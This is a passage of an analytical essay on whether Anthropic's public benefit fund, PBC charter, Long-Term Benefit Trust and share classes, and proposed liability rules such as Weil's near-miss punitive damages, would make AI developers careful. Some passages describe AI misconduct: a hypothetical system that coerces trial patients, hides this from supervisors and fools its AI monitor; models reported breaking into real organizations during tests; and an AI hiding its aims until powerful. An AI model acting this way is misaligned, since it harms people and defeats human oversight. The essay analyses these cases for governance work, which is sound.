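The Public Benefit Fund's top-ups have a similar effect on anyone at Anthropic who hopes to do good with the fund's money. If the share price rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from $70 billion to nearly $150 billion. If the price fell by half, the fund would keep all its shares and be worth $35 billion.

A generous developer could then persuade itself to take more risk than a greedy one. In the example, skipping care adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, or 10,000 deaths on average, and saves $30 billion. If 5% of that went to the best malaria charities, which by common estimates save a life for roughly $5,000, the $1.5 billion would save 300,000 people. Charities could not keep saving lives at that price, and the people put at risk never agreed to the exchange. If the catastrophe were extinction, the added half a percentage point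 would mean 40 million deaths on average, far more than the lives saved. But a sincere altruist who expected only medium-sized disasters could find the argument persuasive.

The gifts may also affect the people who scrutinize the companies. TechCrunch's interviews, as UA.News reports them, suggest that much of the staff's money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Some of Anthropic's most likely critics would then have budgets that rise and fall with its share price. They could still criticize the company, but they would have a new financial interest in its success.

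Supporters mostly point to the fund's scale. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the philosopher Peter Singer calls it a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but told the Associated Press, in a story Boston 25 News carried, that he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what it was doing. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, described it as an intention to do things in the future. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure".

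The complaint about control has some basis, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. An American private foundation must normally pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, which for $70 billion would be $3.5 billion. The fund does not have to do this, and it can disclose less. Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says this legal form gives companies more freedom in how they use the money. Mittendorf says it also allows payments to individuals that a charity could not make, though such payments raise the question of how the public benefits. Anthropic has promised more details about how it will run the fund.

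Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. The nonprofit still gains when the shares rise, but unlike the founders, who have only made a pledge, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot simply change their minds.

None of this stock would help victims much if a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, because the fund's shares, and any that employees and founders had not yet given away, would lose nearly all their value. The fund could protect some money beforehand by gradually selling shares and buying government bonds, but Anthropic has not said when the fund will start to sell, and the $70 billion would cover less than half of one percent of the losses in the hypothetical catastrophe.

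## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Profit caps and gifts of stock change what a developer's owners gain. Lawmakers and founders have also tried to change who makes a developer's decisions and whose interests those people may consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares has the right to choose most of its board.

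### The duty to balance

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect the directors of an ordinary company to work for the shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, in a dispute with eBay, which owned part of it. The owners said their tactics protected a community service from eBay's commercial aims, but the judge held that people who run a for-profit company cannot openly adopt a policy of not increasing its value for the shareholders.

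Courts seldom overrule an honest business decision. The directors of the hypothetical developer could therefore spend $30 billion on care, even though this leaves the owners $25 billion worse off on average, and justify it by explaining that a catastrophe would ruin the company. They would have less freedom if they were selling the company for cash, because directors must then usually take the best price, even if the highest bidder is the most reckless.

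Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, in force since 2013, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. This gives them more discretion than directors of an ordinary corporation have. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit".

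To satisfy this duty, directors need only inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision that no sensible business person would approve. Section 365 does not fix how much weight each interest gets. Skipping care gains the hypothetical company $25 billion and costs everyone else $95 billion, so directors who counted each dollar lost by outsiders as 27 cents or more would pay for care. Directors who counted it as ten cents would skip care, and they could still say they had balanced the interests.

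Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest in this balancing. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on Anthropic's board and each own about $20 billion of its stock, yet the law would ordinarily treat them as disinterested. Experiments with auditors and mock litigants, however, suggest that much smaller stakes bias honest people.

Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue the directors over how they balance competing interests, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore made lawsuits much easier to start. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake was worth about $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a worried charity could afford. The charity would probably lose, because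 the directors need to show so little. Even if it won, most charters excuse directors from paying damages for this kind of mistake, so at best it would get an order to reconsider.

People who bear the risk but own no shares have no claim under these sections. Section 365 states that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. If a model injures them, they can sue the company for their injuries, as they could any company, but they cannot sue beforehand on the ground that the directors ignored them. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and no outside auditor has to check the report.

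When Anthropic explained its governance in 2023, it acknowledged that the PBC form allowed its directors to consider the public's interests but did not make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with those interests. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a PBC, but its strongest outside check comes from promises its nonprofit parent made to two attorneys general, not from PBC law.

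### Dropping the status

Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote before a PBC could become an ordinary company, but lawmakers removed that requirement in 2020. A PBC can now drop the status the same way it makes most other changes to its charter. The board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it, unless the charter requires a higher threshold.

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of an AI developer giving up its benefit corporation status. It registered in 2023 under Nevada's benefit corporation law, not Delaware's, and had dropped the status by May 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier that year for abandoning its public mission. Hardly anyone outside xAI noticed the change until CNBC found it in state records and reported it in August 2025. Musk controlled the company, so he needed nobody else's agreement, and outsiders had no right to object.

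A company can also remain a public benefit corporation but reword its purpose. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later replaced this with the phrase about long-term benefit. The newer wording probably covers catastrophic risk better, but neither version mentions it.

### The trust's design

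Anthropic's founders wanted most directors to answer to someone other than investors. Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which became the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The company expected the trust to leave ordinary business alone and focus on extreme events, for example by ensuring that executives had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks as well as to reach the market first.

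*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the trust works. All three helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and issued all of it to the trust. The stock carries almost no financial rights, but it lets the trustees elect some of the directors, at first one of five, rising to three as time passed and the company raised more money. By 2026 the trust held four of the board's seven seats.

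Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim and has no beneficiaries, so its founding documents have to give someone else the power to enforce it. That power belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public cannot sue the trustees, nor can it sue the directors over how they balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit.

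The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one year at a time. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse a request if it needs to protect customers' confidential information or if finding the information would take clearly unreasonable effort.

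Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. A trustee of the hypothetical developer would gain nothing from the $25 billion that the owners save by skipping care, so the savings would not tempt the trustee. But the trustees elect directors to oversee the people who run the company, rather than running it themselves, and Anthropic does not say that those directors must also be financially disinterested.

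Only one of the first five trustees remains: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty in late October. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded a research group that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. None of the current four has made a career in that field, and thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

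### The shares after the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Only two of them carry a claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
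| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gains votes whenever Anthropic issues more Class A shares. If Class A holders had 10 billion votes in total, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that four founders are therefore enough to decide any general vote. If the founders cannot form a majority, perhaps because some abstain, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders.

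According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, founder control can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, the company takes back the Class F share without payment, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but investors still could not replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term.

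The trust's single share has no expiry date. The trust held 1,000 shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. This did not change the trust's voting power because the votes are assigned to the class as a whole, regardless of how many shares it contains.

The trust can fill three of its four board seats freely, but its choice for the fourth, the board's seventh director, also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules normally reserve nominating committees for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's right to elect most of the board makes it a "controlled company".

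### What can override the trust

Commentators disagree about how easily anyone could overrule the trustees or abolish the trust, partly because they have read different documents from different years.

In 2023, Anthropic and its lawyers said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. They called this a failsafe for an untested design, and said the necessary majority would grow along with the trust's power. The company did not say how large these majorities had to be, and a forum post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could undo the trust.

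A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found some of the voting thresholds in the company's charter. One way to change the trust's position required 85% of all voting stock, excluding the trust's own votes. Another required several separate majorities, including 75% of most of the investors' preferred stock. Amending the charter this way also required three-quarters of the board. The author concluded that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to give it up, but admitted that this reading "seems crazy".

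By October 2026 Anthropic had amended the charter again. The blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other holders. Any provision for bypassing the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The prospectus appeared less than three weeks later. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. This is one reader's account, but it is the most relevant of these because it covers the current structure. It would also explain what the employees' shares are for, which according to Anthropic's cover page carry votes only on "certain limited matters". If thezvi is right, the trust will be weakest while the founders are still there, because this way of overruling it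 should disappear once the Class F and Class E shares expire.

The trust also has some protection against losing control in a sale. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before anyone transferred half or more of the voting power. According to loops, Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance if it plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model. KSL reports that if the Class T share ever passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

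### The trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. Test results worry the trustees, who want the company to spend another six months on safety work. The founders plan to release the model next week because they think the delay would let a less careful rival take the market.

The trustees cannot forbid the release. They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, because they act only through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can advise the company to wait or ask those directors to make it wait. A majority of the board could order a delay and replace a chief executive who ignored it. The law would protect directors who voted for the delay, since a PBC's board may put the people at risk ahead of the shareholders' profit.

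The result would depend on a few votes. The table assumes that the three directors the founders elect vote with the founders, and that the listing left in place the charter rule under which the chief executive normally breaks a tie.

| The trust's four seats | Votes for delay | Votes for release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four directors want to wait | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| One of them sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |
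| One seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Dario Amodei decides |

The trustees could remove a director who sided with the founders. If that director held one of the three seats the trust fills freely, the trustees could appoint a replacement and win the vote 4 to 3. If they removed the seventh director, the replacement would need the nominating committee's consent. If the committee kept refusing, the seat could stay empty and the board tied, and Dario Amodei would then decide in favour of the release.

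If the trustees got their four votes, the founders' 50.1% would not help them directly, because the Class F share cannot elect or remove the trust's directors. On thezvi's reading, the founders could instead ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Employees' votes depend on their charity pledges, so the staff with the most say would be those whose causes would lose the most if the delay hurt the share price. But many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trustees.

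The founders could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated. If the trustees delayed one release and the developer's researchers all left for a rival, the delay might make the rival's next release more dangerous.

The founders can also act faster than the trustees. Managers can go ahead unless the board stops them, while the trustees must first learn about the danger, agree among themselves, persuade four directors and perhaps find a new one. The trustees could do this in a few months but would struggle to do it in a week.

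### The case for founder control

The founders' voting control looks better if they want to hold back a profitable model that investors want released. In most listed companies, angry shareholders could elect new directors, who could then replace the chief executive. At Anthropic, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google have no general votes, though together they own stock worth more than $300 billion. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has told investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose, so they would find it hard to claim that it had misled them.

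The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic told investors its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company also said the structure would make an unwanted merger or takeover harder. This is a reasonable concern for a company that might own very dangerous models. Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

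The founders can also keep control without keeping much of their stock. Investors usually dislike this, because someone with 50.1% of the votes and a tiny stake loses little if the shares fall. It may be an advantage for catastrophic risk, because a founder who had given away nearly all their stock would still have a vote on the company's future but would gain little personally from rushing a release. At present, however, the founders still hold almost all of their shares, so they have both the votes and a financial incentive to rush.

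The Straits Times points to Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Founder control therefore also blocks shareholders who want more caution. Some of Anthropic's new shareholders might want more caution, including diversified funds that would lose far more in a catastrophe than they could ever earn from their Anthropic shares.

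Critics of the shareholders' failsafe object that the trust cannot restrain the owners if the owners can remove it. But an irremovable trust would leave great influence over a powerful technology with five unelected people who choose their own successors. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not yet ready to offer the structure as an example for others. A government could appoint some of the trustees, or hold the right to enforce the trust, which would give the public some influence without letting the owners remove the trust. However, officials would then have influence over a private company, and many people would distrust that as much as they distrust the founders.

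### Whether the structure has changed decisions

Anthropic has paused some of its work for safety reasons. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. These pauses slowed the development of its models, so they probably put the company at some disadvantage.

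Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In September, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down together. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down on its own. According to thezvi, Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic could again argue that less careful rivals are dangerous, but any competitor could make the same argument, and it would please an investor who cared only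 about money.

The pauses and the weaker pledge are not evidence of what the trust did. The trustees do not set strategy, and managers and directors could have made both decisions without them. Anthropic's earlier policies required the board to consult the trust about changes, but the trustees could only advise, and outsiders do not know what they said. Worried customers and the risk of lawsuits would also have given companies without a trust good reason to pause after their models had broken into other people's systems.

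The dates make the trust's role even harder to judge. Anthropic dropped the pledge seven weeks before it announced, on April 14, 2026, that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, apparently one of those directors, resigned in May, ending the majority after only a few weeks. The trust had not replaced him by early October, so the board had three directors from the trust and three others when Anthropic paused its tests and training in August. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he asked whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027.

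The trust might still influence decisions without the public seeing it. If the founders expect the trust's directors to reject a reckless plan, they may never propose it, and to outsiders it would look as if the trustees had done nothing. Publishing the trustees' advice after a delay would help outsiders tell whether the trust has influence, and so would an open disagreement, such as the trustees removing a director whom the founders wanted to keep. So far the public has mostly seen the trustees make appointments and leave one seat empty for about five months when filling it could have given their appointees a board majority.

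## Making developers liable for losses they cannot pay

A trust or a charter can change who runs a developer, but in a disaster the owners still lose only what their shares were worth. Some legal scholars want to increase that loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would charge developers for the dangers that smaller accidents reveal. Others would make rival developers or shareholders pay the damages that a developer cannot.

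### What victims must prove now

American accident law already covers AI, and judges in each state make most of it. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger. Someone injured by an AI model must usually prove negligence, which means identifying a precaution the developer should have taken. Deciding not to build the model doesn't count as a precaution, so if the hypothetical developer was careful and its model still caused a catastrophe, the victims would probably get nothing.

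Strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, applies to activities that the law treats as "abnormally dangerous". Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. Courts decide whether an activity qualifies by asking how large the risk is, how much of it care would remove, and how useful and common the activity is. Few companies train frontier models and care does not remove all the danger, so AI might qualify. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the category, and usually don't apply this rule to manufacturers once they have sold the dangerous object. Product liability is stricter than negligence in many states, but most courts that have considered the question do not count software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

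When a criminal uses a model to hurt people, the developer can argue that it was not responsible for the crime. That argument is weak if the misuse was foreseeable, and Anthropic's prospectus warned about misuse in biology and hacking. But some courts have protected gun makers from lawsuits over foreseeable shootings because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. Courts could do the same for AI developers, though hardly any cases have yet involved general-purpose models.

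Strict liability alone would not make the invented developer careful, because a catastrophe would cost far more than it could pay.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages for near misses. A near miss is an accident that is small enough to compensate but shows that a much larger one was possible.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, hides this from its human supervisors, and fools a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide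 that $2 billion among the patients as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The jury would estimate the danger as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company trained or released the system. An estimate made in hindsight could be too high, because the accident makes the system look more dangerous than anyone could have known, or too low, because the company will now withdraw the system and it will no longer pose much danger.

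Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*S* is the victim's punitive damages, and *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average *E*ₚ across all victims.

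Suppose a system deceives one group of patients and overcharges another, and both groups lose the same amount. Deception is closely related to the catastrophic risk, so its *E*ₚ is 1, while overcharging has an *E*ₚ of 0.2. The deceived patients would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages.

The $2 billion award in the drug trial would cover the whole risk only if such an accident were certain. If it happens one time in five, the developer pays nothing the other four times, so the award would have to be $10 billion. The formula makes this adjustment if *C*ₜ is the harm the developer should have expected beforehand. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ by adding up the harm the system has actually done, but that would leave out the adjustment.

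### How often near misses must happen

Building the model carelessly creates an expected loss of $200 billion. The company's assets cover $10 billion of that, so damages for near misses must cover the remaining $190 billion in expectation. If the careless model has a 20% chance of a near miss, the award must be $950 billion, which the company has barely enough assets to pay.

If care halves the chance of both a near miss and a catastrophe, the expected loss beyond the company's assets falls to $95 billion and the chance of a near miss falls to 10%. The award is still $950 billion, but the company is half as likely to owe it. The company then expects to lose $50 billion without care and gain $20 billion with it, the same as a company with unlimited assets.

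If the careless model has only a 10% chance of a near miss, the award must be $1,900 billion, nearly twice what the company owns. The table shows the company's expected gain in several cases, excluding ordinary compensation to victims.

| Chance of a near miss without care | What care does to that chance | Build without care | Build with care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages | – | +$140bn | +$115bn |
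| 20% | Halves it | −$50bn | +$20bn |
| 10% | Halves it | +$40bn | +$65bn |
| 10% | Nothing | +$40bn | +$20bn |
| 4% | Halves it | +$100bn | +$95bn |

At 10%, Weil's method can no longer charge the company for all the risk it creates. The careless project becomes profitable again, even though its costs to society still exceed its benefits. The company would nevertheless choose care if care also prevented half of the near misses, because that would halve its chance of losing everything in court. If care prevented only catastrophes, the company would skip it, because the amount it could pay would fall by only $50 billion, even though the award it owed would fall from $1,900 billion to $950 billion.

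Even at 20%, a precaution that prevents only catastrophes is worth buying only if the jury notices it and reduces the award. A developer that expects the same $950 billion bill with or without the precaution has no reason to spend $30 billion on it.

Extinction would be a loss of about $80,000 trillion at $10 million a life, far more than this method can cover. If the chance of a near miss is 20%, a company with $1 trillion could pay enough in damages to cover an extinction risk of at most one in 400,000. The low end of Dario Amodei's range, 10%, is 40,000 times higher. A near miss would bankrupt the company at either level of risk, so the threat of damages would be no greater at the higher one.

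### Objections to punitive damages

The most immediate obstacle is the law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The United States Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. The patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times theirs. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Weil's award would be based almost entirely on the danger to such people, although they were never injured.

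Weil replies that punitive damages exist to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter, and that the recklessness requirement fits this purpose badly. State courts or lawmakers could drop the requirement. He also points to precedents for high multiples. In a 1993 case involving the oil company TXO, the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation, partly because TXO's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded.

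State lawmakers cannot remove a constitutional limit on punitive damages. Suppose a near miss does $10 billion of harm and courts allow nine times that in punitive damages, so the company owes $100 billion. If care cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 10%, it saves the company an expected $10 billion in damages for near misses and $5 billion for catastrophes. The combined $15 billion is half of what care costs.

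A second difficulty is that juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil thinks that organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could help. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate how likely the system was to be capable of taking it, and how likely the system was to take it if capable. The total would be a minimum estimate of the risk, since there may be routes they did not consider. Weil argues that regulators also have to estimate the danger, and have to do so earlier, before a particular system has failed in a way that reveals it.

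In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil adds that juries already assign dollar amounts to pain and suffering, and that their estimates can be rough as long as they are not biased in one direction. This reply fails when the right award is close to the most the company can pay. Suppose a company can pay at most $1,000 billion, the right award is $950 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $475 billion or $1,425 billion. The average award is correct, but the company pays only about $740 billion on average because it cannot pay the larger award in full. The mock jurors in Viscusi's experiments were also poor judges of small risks.

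In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a cruder rule that would multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each warning sign in the accident, such as deception or theft by the AI. A jury can count warning signs more easily than it can estimate a probability, but the resulting damages would be only loosely related to the danger.

Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making catastrophes less likely. Suppose the invented developer can spend $10 billion on filters that cut the chance of a near miss from 20% to 10% but leave the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. The award should then double to $1,900 billion, but the company can't pay that much, so the filters save it $90 billion in expected damages. It would gain $30 billion on average by buying the filters, compared with $20 billion by taking proper care.

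Weil's answer is the *E*ₚ term, which gives most of the punitive damages to victims of accidents that resemble the catastrophe. Developers would then gain little from preventing unrelated accidents. However, the formula yields no damages for a revealing accident that the filters have prevented. Weil thinks this mismatch between small accidents and catastrophes is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it.

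He also accepts that the method fails where near misses are unlikely. The most worrying case is an AI system that hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them, since it might give no warning. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other gaps. Developers could move to countries with weaker laws, and a court may be unable to collect from a foreign company with no local assets, though treaties could require countries to enforce each other's judgments. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials worry more about politics than about damages. Nobody could sensibly sue a company for publishing research that helped a rival catch up and so pushed all developers to move faster.

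Van der Merwe and colleagues, who would rather rely mainly on regulation, worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose the company received $120 billion of the careful project's $180 billion in benefits, and everyone else received the other $60 billion. A company that had to pay for all $100 billion of expected harm, after spending $30 billion on care, would lose $10 billion and abandon a project worth $50 billion to society. Weil would subsidize such projects, which can reward developers for the benefits to others while leaving them liable for the harm.

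### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier AI company cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on insurance guaranty funds. When an American insurer fails, other insurers in the state contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims, usually up to a limit. Riskier AI companies would contribute more, with risk judged by their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. Federal deposit insurance similarly charges riskier banks more.

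Friedman's main hope is that companies would watch one another. A company that might have to pay for a rival's accident would want to see the rival's test results, and would gain from giving away tools that make everyone's models safer. Companies might agree on outside audits, or they might insure each other as many large American law firms do.

If the invented developer had four rivals, each with $1,000 billion, the five companies could pay $5,000 billion between them, a quarter of the cost of the catastrophe. The developer would still have only its own $1,000 billion to lose, so it would be no more careful unless the rivals put pressure on it. Care would save the rivals $20 billion in expected payments and the developer $5 billion. The total of $25 billion is less than the $30 billion cost of care, so the companies would not pay for it even if all five acted together. They would need more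 than $6,000 billion between them for care to be worth the cost. Alphabet and Microsoft alone were worth more than that at the start of 2026, so the rule might work if it covered companies of that size.

The savings from care would be split among the rivals, at $5 billion each, so each would prefer that the others do the monitoring. A company might also take less care if it knew that others would pay for the harm it caused. Insurance provides some evidence for this. Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that insurers' investments became riskier after states created guaranty funds, mostly at insurers owned by shareholders rather than policyholders.

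Friedman would limit this by making rivals pay only after the company at fault has used up all its assets. He would consider an exception if bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let less careful owners buy the company's technology. The company could then treat its rivals' payments as loans. He adds that the public now bears the cost of recklessness, and that rivals could do something to curb it.

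The proposed formula is a weaker protection because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its carelessness. A large company that takes care could therefore owe more than a reckless start-up.

Companies that meet to discuss safety could also collude on prices or on keeping newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. But an exemption would make it harder to stop companies from agreeing on a low standard of safety. Courts treat a departure from industry practice as evidence of negligence, so a lax standard that every company followed could protect them all from liability. Shared liability would then do little, since rivals owe nothing unless a court finds the company that caused the loss liable.

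### Billing the shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders liable for the unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. After the hypothetical catastrophe, the owner of 14% of the developer would owe $2.66 trillion. An investor as rich as Google could pay much of that.

Hansmann and Kraakman had to decide which shareholders would be liable, because owners would rush to sell after hearing of an accident. They proposed to hold liable whoever owned the shares when the victims sued, when managers first realized that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved, whichever came first. A founder who sold a year before anyone suspected a problem would owe nothing.

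The United States once had a milder version of this rule for banks. From 1863, shareholders of a failed national bank could owe up to the face value of their shares in addition to losing their investment, and most states adopted similar rules for the banks they chartered. After 1913, national bank shareholders who sold their shares in the 60 days before a failure could still owe this money. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller reported in 1992 that the officials winding up failed national banks had collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders.

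Several studies suggest that this double liability made banks more careful. Benjamin Esty (1998) found that early twentieth-century banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their own funds shrank, which is when limited liability most encourages risk-taking. Richard Grossman (2001) found that double liability reduced risk-taking in ordinary times but did not keep banks stable during widespread financial trouble. Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs later compared about 4,200 banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into serious trouble nearly 30% more often than those whose shareholders could owe more.

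People still bought bank shares under double liability, which weakens the argument that investors will not accept any liability beyond their investment. But the Depression left many small shareholders with unexpected bills, and Congress phased out double liability for national banks in the 1930s as federal deposit insurance began to protect depositors instead.

Doubling the owners' stake in the invented developer to $2,000 billion would not be enough on its own, because taking care would save the owners only $10 billion, a third of what it costs. Combined with Weil's punitive damages, the larger stake would just cover the $1,900 billion award that the original stake could not when near misses happened 10% of the time. If courts collected only half of what shareholders owed, as happened with the banks, the total would be $1,500 billion, enough to charge for the full risk if near misses happened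 about 13% of the time.

### Bills to limit developers' liability

Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. The best-known attempt is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person.

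The developer could qualify by writing and publishing its own safety plan, following it before the release, and publishing a summary of its test results. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

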